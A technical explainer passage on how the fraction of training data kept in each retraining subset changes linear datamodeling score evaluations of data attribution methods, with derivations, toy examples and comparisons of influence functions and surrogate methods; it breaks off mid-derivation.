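# How the fraction of training data kept in each subset affects linear datamodeling score evaluations

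## How the linear datamodeling score works and where the kept fraction enters

Data attribution traces a trained model's output back to its training examples. An attribution method takes one output, such as a classifier's confidence in its label for a particular photograph (the *query*), and scores each training example by its effect on that output. Researchers use these scores to explain errors, find mislabeled data and choose what to train on. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, is a standard test of how good the scores are. The evaluator retrains the model on random subsets of its training data and checks whether the attribution method predicted the results. The evaluator must choose what share of the data each subset keeps, called the kept fraction, α. This choice can change both what the LDS measures and which methods do well on it.

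*Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) developed a way to find which training images a classifier's prediction depends on. In an example from the slides presenting the work, a classifier labels a test photograph "boat" with 71% confidence, but labels it "airplane" when retrained without nine particular training images. The paper also searched for critical sets of training images for 300 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. For about half of the 300, it estimated that removing about 250 or fewer well-chosen training images would make the classifier get the test image wrong. For a fifth, removing fewer than 40 would be enough. Retraining without the chosen images confirmed the estimate in over 90% of cases.

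An attribution score implies a counterfactual claim about how a model's output would have changed if the training data had been different. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) criticized the existing ways of checking such claims. Judging whether the top-scoring images resemble the query is subjective. Retraining without each example in turn takes too much computation on a large dataset. Using the scores for another task, such as finding mislabeled examples, makes the result depend on the peculiarities of that task. Their alternative, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), turns a check that Ilyas and colleagues had used on their own method into a score for attribution methods in general. The check measures how well a method predicts the outcome of training on new random subsets of the data.

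### The procedure

Let the training set have N examples. Let $f_q(S,\xi)$ be the output on query $q$ of a model trained on subset $S$ with random seed $\xi$, which fixes the initial weights, the order of the data and so on. For a classifier, Park and colleagues use the log-odds of the correct class as the output, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that class. Let $\tau_q(i)$ be the score that the attribution method gives to training example $i$. The evaluator then does the following.

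1. Draw M random subsets of the training set, $S_1,\dots,S_M$, each with αN examples.
2. Train R models on each subset, with different seeds, and average their outputs on the query. The averaging reduces seed noise, the variation that has nothing to do with the data.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. This sum is the method's prediction.
4. Rank the M subsets by average output and again by predicted output, and compute the Spearman correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.
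5. Do the same for every query and average the correlations.

In symbols,

$$\mathrm{LDS}_\alpha=\frac1Q\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\rho\Big(\{\bar f_q(S_j)\}_{j=1}^{M},\ \{g_q(S_j)\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big),$$

$$\bar f_q(S)=\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R} f_q(S,\xi_r),\qquad g_q(S)=\sum_{i\in S}\tau_q(i),$$

where ρ is the Spearman correlation and Q the number of queries. A value of 1 means that the method put the subsets in exactly the right order for every query, and a value near 0 means that its ordering was no better than chance. The subscript α follows Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. Park and colleagues leave it out of their notation, which makes it easy to forget that the LDS is a family of scores, one for each α.

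As a toy example, suppose a training set has six examples, and an attribution method gives them scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.6 for one query. With α = 0.5, each subset keeps three examples. The evaluator draws five subsets and trains two models on each.

| Subset | Examples kept | Sum of scores | Two retrained outputs | Average output | Rank by sum | Rank by output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
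| S₁ | 1, 2, 4 | 1.4 | 3.1, 2.7 | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| S₂ | 1, 3, 6 | 0.5 | 2.2, 2.6 | 2.4 | 3 | 2 |
| S₃ | 2, 3, 5 | 0.6 | 1.9, 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 | 3 |
| S₄ | 3, 4, 5 | 0.1 | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.7 | 4 | 5 |
| S₅ | 2, 5, 6 | −0.2 | 1.0, 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 4 |

When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation is $1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{M(M^2-1)}$, where $d_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of subset j. Here four of the differences are 1 or −1 and one is 0, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. With only five subsets this is weak evidence, because a random ordering does at least as well one time in fifteen. Real evaluations use many more subsets. Park and colleagues drew 100, trained five models on each and averaged over 2,000 queries. Every query and every attribution method under comparison uses the same 500 models, so most of the computation in an LDS evaluation is done only once.

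Scores on real networks are usually well below 0.8. On CIFAR-10, with half the data in each subset, Park and colleagues measured an LDS of about 0.27 for their own method, TRAK, computed from 20 trained models. Datamodels, the method of Ilyas and colleagues, reached about 0.20 with 5,000 models, and more with additional models. An influence function implemented using only the network's last layer scored about 0.04. Seed noise that remains after averaging explains part of the gap between these scores and 1.

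The word "linear" refers to the addition of scores in step 3. Adding up scores makes sense only if the effect of a group of examples is roughly the sum of their separate effects. *Bergson* (2026), a paper on an open-source attribution library, states this assumption for the methods that the library implements, and Park and colleagues argue that most attribution methods rely on it, often tacitly. A subset's effect can also contain an *interaction*, a part that is not a sum of separate effects, which the sum in step 3 cannot capture. As *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out, different functions of the training subset can share the same list of individual scores and therefore get identical additive predictions. If the output is far from additive in the training examples, this limits the LDS that any method can reach, which is why Park and colleagues prefer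 the log-odds to the loss.

### What leaves the score unchanged

At a fixed α, every subset has the same number of examples, so adding a constant c to every attribution score raises every subset's sum by the same amount, cαN. This doesn't change the order of the subsets, so the LDS stays the same. Multiplying every score by a positive number doesn't change the order either.

In the toy case, adding 10 to each of the six scores turns the five sums into 31.4, 30.5, 30.6, 30.1 and 29.8. Multiplying the original scores by 100 turns the sums into 140, 50, 60, 10 and −20. The correlation is 0.8 both times, but the multiplied scores predict a gap of 160 between S₁ and S₅, while retraining produced a gap of 2.0. A method can therefore be wrong about the size of effects by any factor and still get a high LDS. The constant and the factor can also differ between queries without changing the LDS, because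 the correlation is computed for each query before averaging. So a method could have a perfect LDS and still be useless for telling which of two queries depends more on its training data.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, plotted predicted losses against true losses for models retrained without a random 1% of their data. They plotted their own method's predictions unchanged, but rescaled those of the two baseline methods to match the spread of the true losses. Not needing this rescaling does not raise a method's LDS. Someone who wants to know *how much* a model's loss will rise if a company withdraws its data therefore also needs a measure of absolute error.

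Adding a constant to every example's score is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of subsets only when the subsets are the same size. If some subsets had three examples and others had five, adding 10 to every score would raise the smaller subsets' sums by 30 and the larger ones' by 50, which could change the ranking. Pooling several kept fractions into a single correlation would therefore also test whether a method correctly predicts the overall effect of dataset size.

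Some evaluators use the Pearson correlation, which compares the values themselves instead of their ranks. Both correlations are unaffected by shifts and positive rescaling, but the Spearman correlation is also unaffected by any other transformation of the sums that preserves their order. The difference seems to be small in practice. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) compared the two correlations over 220 combinations of dataset, method and number of models, and they differed by about 0.02 at most.

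### Leave-one-out, influence functions and surrogates

The most literal way to measure the effect of a training example is *leave-one-out*, which takes the difference between the outputs of a model trained on all the data and a model trained without that example. This corresponds to the limit of the LDS in which each subset lacks a single example. The sum of the scores over such a subset is the total of all scores minus the missing example's score, so ranking the subsets amounts to ranking individual examples by their scores. *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024), a software library and benchmark for attribution methods, treats agreement with leave-one-out retraining as a separate metric and measures it with the Pearson correlation, but the idea is the same.

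An *influence function* replaces the removal of an example with a derivative. Give each training example a weight $w_i$ in the loss, equal to 1 in ordinary training and 0 if the example is absent. The influence of example i is the rate at which the model's output changes as its weight moves slightly away from 1, with all the other weights at 1. Ilyas and Engstrom write the resulting prediction as a first-order Taylor expansion around the full dataset:

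$$f(w)\approx f(\mathbf 1)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\Big|_{w=\mathbf 1}(w_i-1).$$

For a subset, each missing example contributes −1 times its derivative and each kept example contributes nothing. The approximation is linear around the full dataset, and removing half the data means extrapolating far from that point.

When the training loss has a single minimum θ* and training reaches it, there is a classical formula for the derivative that requires no retraining. The estimated change in output from removing example i is

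$$\frac1N\,\nabla f_q(\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L_i(\theta^*),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on that example, the gradients are with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. (Bae and colleagues drop the factor 1/N when they define the score, which is harmless under the LDS. The sign is another matter: a score for *removing* an example must change sign before anyone sums it over the examples kept.) Neural networks do not satisfy the conditions of the formula, and practitioners plug in the final parameters of a training run and hope for the best. Ilyas and Engstrom instead compute the derivative exactly, by differentiating through every step of training.

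A *surrogate method* replaces training with a simpler model of it. To build one such model, called a datamodel, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and then, for each query, fitted a linear regression that predicts the output from which training examples were present. A penalty on the size of the coefficients pushes many of them to zero. The coefficients are the attribution scores, so the regression solves nearly the same problem that the LDS tests, which is why Park and colleagues call it an "oracle" of sorts.

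TRAK needs far fewer networks. It approximates a trained network by a function that is linear in the parameters near their final values, which turns the classifier into a logistic regression with gradients as its inputs. Random projection shortens these gradients to a manageable length. TRAK then computes scores by adapting a standard formula for removing one point from a logistic regression, and averages them over several networks, each trained on a different random subset of the data. The scores are in a sense leave-one-out estimates, but averaged over training sets that are already incomplete.

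### From one missing example to half the data

The kept fraction α appears only in step 1 of the procedure, but it determines which models provide the ground truth for evaluating the predictions. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.99, each model is retrained on 49,500 images, and any two random subsets are nearly the same because, on average, only 495 images in one are absent from the other. With α = 0.5, each model is retrained on 25,000 images, and on average half of the images in one subset are absent from the other. The LDS therefore measures how well a method ranks small changes to the original model when α is close to 1, and how well it ranks models that have all lost much of their training data when α is 0.5.

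Authors describe the same choice in different ways. Park and colleagues, Bae and colleagues and Vary and colleagues all use α for the fraction kept, and Ilyas and colleagues call it the subsampling fraction. Ilyas and Engstrom state the fraction dropped, so that their 1% corresponds to α = 0.99. The rule is simply α = 1 − (fraction removed). For CIFAR-10 the conversions look like this:

| Kept fraction α | Removed or dropped | Images kept | Images removed |
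|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99998 (leave-one-out) | 0.002% | 49,999 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 49,500 | 500 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 45,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 37,500 | 12,500 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 5,000 | 45,000 |

Leave-one-out corresponds to α = 1 − 1/N. A phrase such as "10% subsets" is ambiguous because it could mean that 10% of the data is kept (α = 0.1) or removed (α = 0.9). The two readings agree only at 50%. Other papers give a count instead of a fraction. *RL-IF* (2026), a paper on attribution in reinforcement learning, describes removing subsets of 4,096 records before retraining, so readers need N to calculate α = 1 − 4,096/N. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* divides the training data into groups and, in one experiment, evaluates on all 220 ways of keeping three groups out of twelve, so α is one quarter of the groups.

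The evaluator can sum the scores of either the kept examples or the removed ones and get the same LDS, up to sign. The two sums always add to the same total, so ranking subsets by one reverses the ranking by the other. *RL-IF* sums over the removed records and compares the result with the change in performance. With the signs set accordingly, this gives the same correlation as summing over the kept records and comparing with performance.

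The usual setting is α = 0.5. Ilyas and colleagues fitted datamodels at α = 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75. Park and colleagues used 0.5 as the main setting for the LDS and reported some results at 0.75. Later work has mostly kept α = 0.5. *LoRIF* (2026), which proposes a more efficient attribution method for large models, uses it with 100 subsets, and Vary and colleagues use it for their image classifier and both of their language models.

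Surrogate methods have their own kept fraction, which is easy to confuse with the one in the LDS. It is the fraction of the data used to train each network that supplies the scores, and it can differ from the fraction used in the evaluation. Park and colleagues, for example, computed TRAK scores from models trained on half the data and then tested them on subsets with 75% of it. An influence function at the full dataset has no such setting, since its derivative is taken at α = 1. An evaluation at α = 0.5 therefore tests a surrogate fitted on random halves under the conditions it was built for, but tests an influence function about as far from the full dataset as evaluators usually go. This is why people commonly expect influence functions to do better near the full dataset and surrogates to do better far from it.

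## Why the correct scores depend on the kept fraction

If we expect influence functions and surrogates each to do better in their own range, we are assuming that the correct scores at α = 0.99 differ from those at α = 0.5. They can differ even without noise and with unlimited computation, because an example's contribution depends on which other examples are present. A classifier may learn a lot from a photograph of a white horse in snow if it is the only one of its kind, and almost nothing if the training data includes nine similar photographs. The kept fraction determines how many of those nine are likely to be in the subset.

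### The average effect of an example

Let $z_i$ be 1 if a subset contains example i and 0 if it doesn't. Let $f(z)$ be the output on one query after training on that subset, averaged over seeds. Suppose for now that each example enters the subset independently with probability α. The *average effect* of example i at α is

$$a_i(\alpha)=\mathbb E\big[f(z\text{ with }z_i=1)-f(z\text{ with }z_i=0)\big],$$

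where the expectation runs over the presence or absence of all the other examples. At α = 1 everything else is present, so $a_i(1)$ is the leave-one-out effect. At α = 0.5 every combination of the other examples is equally likely.

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* treats $a_i$ as a curve and derives its shape. Any function of the subset has a unique expansion as a polynomial in the inclusions, $f(z)=\sum_A m(A)\prod_{j\in A}z_j$, where A runs over all groups of examples. The terms with two or more examples are the interactions. Averaging then gives

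$$a_i(\alpha)=\sum_{A\ni i}m(A)\,\alpha^{|A|-1}.$$

The term for example i alone has full weight at every α. A term for a pair containing i is weighted by α, the chance that the other example is present, and a term for a triple by α². Without interactions, the correct score is therefore the same at every α. A constant score doesn't rule out interactions, though, because interactions of the same order can cancel. The correct score at α = 0.5 is the *Banzhaf value*, and its average over α from 0 to 1 is the *Shapley value*, both standard ways of dividing credit among the members of a team.

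An attribution method usually gives each training example one score, whatever the value of α. If the correct scores change with α, these fixed scores cannot match them at every α. This mismatch affects the LDS only if the changes go beyond adding the same constant to every score or multiplying every score by the same positive factor, since the LDS ignores both.

### The best additive predictor at each fraction

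The best possible scores at each fraction follow from a result in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022). Harmonic analysis splits a function into uncorrelated pieces, much as one can split a sound into pure tones. The argument below treats training as a black box, so it needs no assumption about the network. It uses p for the inclusion probability, which corresponds to α.

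1. Represent the subset by the vector of inclusions $z_1,\dots,z_N$, each equal to 1 with probability p, independently of the rest.
2. Rescale each inclusion to have mean 0 and variance 1: $\phi_i=\frac{z_i-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$. (The paper writes presence and absence as +1 and −1, which leads to the same $\phi_i$.)
3. For each group A of examples, let $\phi_A$ be the product of the $\phi_i$ in the group, with $\phi_\emptyset=1$. Independence makes any two different products uncorrelated. Together they form the *p-biased Fourier basis*, and every output function has exactly one expansion $f=\sum_A\hat f_A\phi_A$. The coefficients $\hat f_A$ depend on p, although f itself does not.
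4. Changing $z_i$ from 0 to 1 raises $\phi_i$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The output therefore changes by $\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\sum_{A\ni i}\hat f_A\,\phi_{A\setminus\{i\}}$. On average every term vanishes except the one for example i alone, so $a_i(p)=\hat f_{\{i\}}/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is the paper's Proposition 2.1.
5. Now predict f by $\theta_0+\sum_i\theta_iz_i$. Since the pieces are uncorrelated, the mean squared error splits into separate squares:

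$$\mathbb E\Big[\big(f-\theta_0-\textstyle\sum_i\theta_iz_i\big)^2\Big]=c(\theta)^2+p(1-p)\sum_i\big(\theta_i-a_i(p)\big)^2+\sum_{|A|\ge2}\hat f_A^2,$$

where $c(\theta)$ is the error in the mean, which $\theta_0$ can always remove. The best choice is $\theta_i=a_i(p)$, and the error that remains is the total weight of the interactions. This is Theorem 2.2.

Among additive predictors, the one with the lowest squared error also has the highest Pearson correlation with the model's output. So the average effects at α are the correct scores for an LDS at α that uses Pearson correlation instead of Spearman. As p approaches 1, the average effects become the leave-one-out effects, which are roughly what influence functions are meant to estimate. At p = 0.5, the average effects are the coefficients that a linear datamodel would converge to with unlimited retrained models and no penalty on its coefficients.

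The same algebra gives the correlation that any other list of scores θ would reach:

$$\text{correlation at }\alpha=\cos\big(\theta,a(\alpha)\big)\times\sqrt{1-\text{interaction share}},$$

where the cosine is that of the angle between the list θ and the list of average effects, and the interaction share is the part of the output's variance that comes from interactions. The second factor is a ceiling that applies to every attribution method alike. For a single query, then, two methods can change places between one α and another only because the average effects have turned away from one list and toward the other.

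Ilyas and colleagues had already proved a special case. When the subsets are random halves of the data, the least-squares weights for predicting whether a model classifies an image correctly converge, up to a constant factor, to the difference in accuracy between models trained with and without each example. Saunshi and colleagues extended the link to every p and to penalized regressions. A penalty on the squared coefficients shrinks all of them by the same factor, which doesn't change the LDS. The penalty that Ilyas and colleagues used, λ times the sum of absolute coefficients, moves each coefficient toward zero by $\frac{\lambda}{2p(1-p)}$ and sets any smaller than that to zero. The cutoff is 2λ at p = 0.5 and about 10.5λ at p = 0.95, so the same penalty sets many more coefficients to zero when the subsets are close to the full dataset.

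### Two duplicates and one unique example

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Examples 1 and 2 are duplicates, and example 3 is unique. The output is 1 if at least one duplicate is present, plus 0.2 if example 3 is present:

$$f=z_1+z_2-z_1z_2+0.2\,z_3.$$

Adding example 1 raises the output by 1 if example 2 is missing and changes nothing otherwise. Examples 1 and 2 therefore each have an average effect of 1 − α, while example 3 has an average effect of 0.2 at every α. The leave-one-out scores are (0, 0, 0.2), and the average effects at α = 0.5 are (0.5, 0.5, 0.2).

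To find out how well each list predicts the output at a given α, write q = 1 − α. The part of the output that depends on the duplicates is 0 with probability q² and 1 otherwise, so its variance is q²(1 − q²). The part from example 3 has variance 0.04αq. The total is αq·V, with V = q² + q + 0.04. A predictor $\sum_i\theta_iz_i$ has variance $\alpha q\sum_i\theta_i^2$, and its covariance with the output is $\alpha q\sum_i\theta_ia_i(\alpha)$. The factor αq cancels, which leaves

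$$\text{correlation}=\frac{\sum_i\theta_i\,a_i(\alpha)}{\sqrt{\sum_i\theta_i^2}\,\sqrt V}.$$

The correlation is $0.2/\sqrt V$ for the leave-one-out scores and $(q+0.04)/\sqrt{0.54\,V}$ for the α = 0.5 scores. At α = 0.5, V is 0.79 and the correlations are about 0.23 and 0.83, respectively. At α = 0.95, V is 0.0925 and they are about 0.66 and 0.40. The two correlations are equal when $q+0.04=0.2\sqrt{0.54}$, which gives q ≈ 0.107 and α ≈ 0.89.

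| α | Average effects | Correlation of leave-one-out scores | Correlation of α = 0.5 scores | Best additive correlation | Interaction share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 32% |
| 0.75 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 60% |
| 0.95 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 51% |
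| 0.99 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 20% |

Both lists of scores are exact, but they measure different quantities, and each does much worse than the other in the setting that favors the other. Spearman correlations, with average ranks for ties, show the same reversal. At α = 0.5, the correlation is 0.57 for the leave-one-out scores and 0.81 for the other scores. At α = 0.95, it is 0.97 for the leave-one-out scores and 0.53 for the others.

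In the last column, the share of the variance due to interactions climbs from 32% at α = 0.5 to a peak of about 61% near α = 0.88, then falls. Removing less data therefore doesn't always make the output more nearly additive, even though it means a smaller change. For the two duplicates alone, the share is α/(2 − α), which rises toward 100% as α approaches 1. Near the full dataset, removing one duplicate does nothing, so almost all the variation that the pair causes comes from the rare subsets that lack both. Example 3 eventually pulls the share down because it is missing much more often than both duplicates are at once. When some leave-one-out effects are nonzero, the output for a fixed dataset does become additive as α approaches 1, but it may become nearly additive only at fractions much closer to 1 than those evaluators use.

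### Redundancy in larger groups

Suppose m training examples are interchangeable and any one of them is enough to produce their full effect. Each example then matters only when the subset contains none of the others, so its average effect is $(1-\alpha)^{m-1}$ of the full effect. For a group of ten, that is 0.39 at α = 0.1 and 0.002 at α = 0.5. Redundant examples therefore matter little when most of the data is kept and more when much of it is removed. The larger the group, the more data must be removed before its members have a noticeable effect.

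Complementary examples instead have larger effects as α increases. If k examples help a query only when all of them are present, each has an average effect of $\alpha^{k-1}$. With k = 3, the effect is 0.25 at α = 0.5 and 0.90 at α = 0.95. Raising α toward 1 therefore increases the scores of complementary examples relative to those of examples with substitutes.

Training examples can be redundant without being exact duplicates. Saunshi and colleagues study an output that is 1 when more than half of a set of related training examples is present, and 0 otherwise. This crudely models the finding that a network often needs several similar training examples to get a test example right. With eleven such examples (again an invented number), adding or removing one changes the output only when exactly five of the other ten are present. The probability of this is 0.25 at α = 0.5 but 0.0015 at α = 0.9.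 But removing six of the eleven guarantees that the output is 0. The paper proves that for any α above one half, the effect of deleting a fixed share of the set can exceed the sum of the individual effects by a factor that grows exponentially with the number deleted.

The choice of output can remove this dependence. Saunshi and colleagues also consider a smoother version, in which the probability of the correct label is a sigmoid function of the share of related examples present. The probability levels off near 1, but its log-odds are exactly linear in the inclusions, so every curve $a_i(\alpha)$ is flat and the same scores are correct at every fraction. This is a reason to use log-odds as the output in the LDS, as Park and colleagues do. But the linearity follows from the assumed sigmoid, so it does not show that a real network's log-odds are linear.

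Ilyas and colleagues describe how redundancy in the training data would affect a datamodel. For example, if the test image shows a plane against a blue sky and nearly every subset contains plenty of similar photographs, the output hardly varies, and the regression gives each of those photographs little weight even if their total effect is large. With a smaller α, some subsets lack most of the similar photographs, and the regression can divide the effect among them. A larger α is better for an atypical test image that depends on only a few training images. At small α, those few are usually missing along with much of the rest of the training set, and the regression tends to spread their effect over many other images.

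Some of their results fit this account. For one CIFAR-10 test image, the datamodel fitted at α = 0.1 gave its largest weights to near-duplicates that the datamodel fitted at α = 0.5 did not pick out. For other images, the reverse happened. This evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison uses selected images and the α = 0.1 datamodel was fitted on five times as many retrained networks (1.5 million against 300,000).

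A simulation in the same paper gives cleaner evidence. It replaces the neural network with a linear regression on 125 training examples, with 150 yes-or-no features that each occur in 10% to 50% of the examples on average. The researchers fitted datamodels to a million random subsets at each of several values of α, enough to make sampling error negligible. They tested how well each datamodel predicted the effect of removing every example with a given feature from the full dataset. Datamodels with higher α did best for rare features, and those with lower α did best for common ones. So the best α for the scores can depend on how many examples someone wants to remove, even when the removal always starts from the full dataset.

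*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* also found redundancy in small neural networks trained on arithmetic expressions with two to five operators. It split the training expressions for each operator count into two random halves, giving eight groups, and trained networks on all 256 combinations of groups with three seeds each. At the end of training, the two halves of the five-operator data were redundant for five-operator test questions. On average, adding one half raised accuracy by 0.20 less when the other half was present than when it was absent. Earlier, around the time the networks learned the task, the same two halves had been complementary. The slope of an average-effect curve can therefore change sign during training, so the correct scores at the same α may differ between models trained for different lengths of time.

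### How much of the output is additive

With so many possible interactions, it is not obvious that any additive predictor should fit a neural network at all. Saunshi and colleagues suggest a reason based on *noise stability*, which measures how similar the outputs are for two overlapping training sets. Draw a subset z, then make a second subset z′ by keeping each example's status (in or out) with probability ρ and otherwise drawing it again. At p = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, the second subset contains on average 55% of the examples in the first, instead of the 50% expected by chance. The noise stability is

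$$h(\rho)=\mathbb E[f(z)f(z')]=\sum_A\hat f_A^2\,\rho^{|A|}.$$

For small ρ, the interactions almost vanish from this sum, because each carries a factor of ρ² or less. If h(ρ) is nonetheless close to its maximum, $h(1)=\mathbb E[f^2]$, then the interactions must be small. Theorem 3.1 makes this precise:

$$\frac{\sum_{|A|\ge2}\hat f_A^2}{\sum_A\hat f_A^2}\le\frac{1-h(\rho)/h(1)}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The paper expects high stability because two training sets overlap, and with enough data a network's test behavior should depend little on the examples they don't share.

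They also estimated the left-hand side directly. Since h is a polynomial in ρ, one can estimate it at a few values of ρ, fit a low-degree polynomial and read off the constant and linear parts. The remainder is the weight of the interactions. The number of networks this requires does not grow with the number of training examples, whereas fitting a datamodel generally requires more for a larger dataset.

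The experiment used networks trained on sets of 5,000 images from a pool of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. It sampled 600 pairs of sets for each of ρ = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, with ten networks trained on each set, or 12,000 networks per value of ρ. The output was the margin, the log of the ratio between the probability of the correct label and that of the most likely wrong one. Of 1,000 test images, about 44% had a normalized noise stability above 0.9, and almost half had an estimated interaction weight below a tenth of the total. The fit was worst for images near the decision boundary, where the average margin is close to zero. Some noise remained in the estimates, as those based on ρ = 0.05 and 0.1 had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with those based on ρ = 0.1 and 0.2.

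These results are weaker evidence for additivity than they may appear, because the total in the denominator includes $\hat f_\emptyset^2$, the square of the mean output, which doesn't help rank subsets. An output that varies little around a large mean has high noise stability and a small normalized residual, whether or not its variation is additive. In the example with two duplicates, the normalized residual is 7% at α = 0.5, while interactions make up 32% of the variance. At α = 0.95, the normalized residual is 0.16% and interactions make up 51% of the variance. This probably also explains part of the link with the decision boundary, since images with a large average margin have a large squared mean in the denominator. Where the average margin is near zero, the normalized residual is roughly the interaction share of the variance, and these images had the worst fits.

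Measurements that leave out the mean vary widely. In the arithmetic experiment, interactions accounted for about 22% of the variance across the 256 combinations at the end of training, and up to about 66% at earlier checkpoints. The same paper divided AG News, a collection of news articles in four classes, into ten groups by class and refitted a simple classifier on every combination. Refitting was deterministic, so there was no seed noise. A linear predictor fitted to half of the combinations had a normalized squared error of 0.48 on the rest, while one that allows interactions had an error of 0.014. However, ten large groups are an unfavorable case for additivity, because some combinations lack an entire class and the total amount of data varies greatly between combinations.

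All these measurements weight subsets as at p = 0.5, so they don't show how the interaction share or the average effects change with α. Saunshi and colleagues acknowledge that a function could in principle behave very differently at p = 0.5 and p = 0.6, but think that a trained network probably changes little when its training set grows by 20%. LDS evaluations can involve a much larger change, since going from α = 0.5 to α = 0.99 nearly doubles the data. In the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, CIFAR-10 networks reached 71.6% test accuracy at α = 0.1, 89.6% at α = 0.5 and 93.0% on the full dataset. Although accuracy rose only modestly between α = 0.5 and the full dataset, the individual average effects could still change a great deal. In particular, test accuracy doesn't show redundancy, because a network that no longer needs a given photograph is just as accurate as before.

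### Independent inclusion and fixed-size subsets

In the theory, each example is included in the subset independently, whereas the LDS uses subsets of a fixed size. The difference is small for large datasets. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5, independent inclusion would give subsets averaging 25,000 images, with a standard deviation of about 112. With a fixed size, the inclusions of any two examples have a correlation of −1/(N − 1), which is negligible for CIFAR-10's N = 50,000 training images.

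Fixing the subset size changes what a score means. A subset of αN examples that lacks example i must contain another example in its place, so comparing the average output with and without i measures the effect of i minus the effect of a typical replacement. The effect subtracted is nearly the same for every example, and subtracting a constant from every score does not change the LDS when all subsets have the same size. The correct scores are therefore determined only up to a constant, whereas they are unique under independent inclusion.

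With very few examples or groups, the leave-one-out and α = 0.5 scores can rank subsets in opposite orders. Suppose the two duplicates and the unique example are the whole training set. The subsets of two examples, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, have outputs of 1, 1.2 and 1.2. The leave-one-out scores sum to 0, 0.2 and 0.2, which ranks the subsets perfectly, while the α = 0.5 scores sum to 1, 0.7 and 0.7, which reverses the ranking. With subsets of one example, the outputs are 1, 1 and 0.2, so the α = 0.5 scores rank the subsets perfectly and the leave-one-out scores reverse the ranking. If the three examples instead belonged to a dataset of 50,000 whose other members had no effect on the query, their inclusions would be practically independent, and the milder correlations in the table above would apply. An evaluation that divides the data into a dozen groups falls between these cases, because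 fixing the number of groups kept gives the inclusions of any two groups a correlation of −1/11.

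## Influence functions: accurate near the full dataset, less so as data is removed

An influence function estimates the slope of the model's output with respect to each example's weight at the full dataset, then extrapolates linearly to smaller subsets. The extrapolation can be inaccurate because the output is not linear in the weights, and this nonlinearity matters more as α falls. The slopes can also be inaccurate because it is hard to differentiate through the training of a neural network. This second error lowers the LDS at every α, including α = 0.99.

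### The expansion error

Let $r_i$ be 1 if a subset lacks example i and 0 if it contains it. Write $g_i$ for the first derivative of the output in the weight of example i, and $c_{ij}$ for the second derivative in the weights of i and j, all at the full dataset. The Taylor series for the retrained output begins

$$f(\mathbf 1-r)=f(\mathbf 1)-\sum_i g_i r_i+\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}c_{ij}\,r_ir_j-\dots$$

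An influence function keeps the first sum and drops everything after it, which is the *expansion error*. On CIFAR-10, removing 1% of the images gives 500 slopes in the first sum and 250,000 curvature terms in the second. Removing half gives 25,000 slopes and 625 million curvature terms. Many of the curvature terms may be tiny or cancel, but their number grows much faster than the number of slopes.

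The series also shows how the correct scores move away from the slopes. Suppose again that each example stays in the subset independently with probability α. If we stop at the second-order terms and average over the other examples, the average effect of example i is

$$a_i(\alpha)\approx g_i-\tfrac12c_{ii}-(1-\alpha)\sum_{j\ne i}c_{ij}.$$

The term $\tfrac12c_{ii}$ appears because removing an example takes its weight from 1 to 0, while the slope is measured only at weight 1. This term doesn't depend on α, so a slope can be inaccurate even for the removal of a single example. The last term is proportional to the share of data removed, so it is 50 times as large at α = 0.5 as at α = 0.99. As before, adding the same constant to all the scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive factor, would not affect the LDS.

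Even the best additive scores miss the interactions. At this order, the interactions have variance $\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^2\sum_{i<j}c_{ij}^2$, and the additive part has variance $\alpha(1-\alpha)\sum_ia_i(\alpha)^2$. If the average effects stay about the same size, the ratio of interaction variance to additive variance is about 25 times as large at α = 0.5 as at α = 0.99.

### The error in the slopes

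For a model with a single best set of parameters, implicit differentiation gives the slopes. Suppose that training minimizes $\sum_i w_iL_i(\theta)+\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, where the second term is a *ridge penalty*, which discourages large parameters. At the minimum θ(w), the gradient is zero:

$$\sum_j w_j\nabla L_j(\theta(w))+\mu\,\theta(w)=0.$$

This holds for every choice of weights, so the derivative of the left side in $w_i$ is also zero:

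$$\nabla L_i+H\,\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial w_i}=0,\qquad H=\sum_j w_j\nabla^2L_j+\mu I.$$

Solving for the change in parameters and applying the chain rule gives

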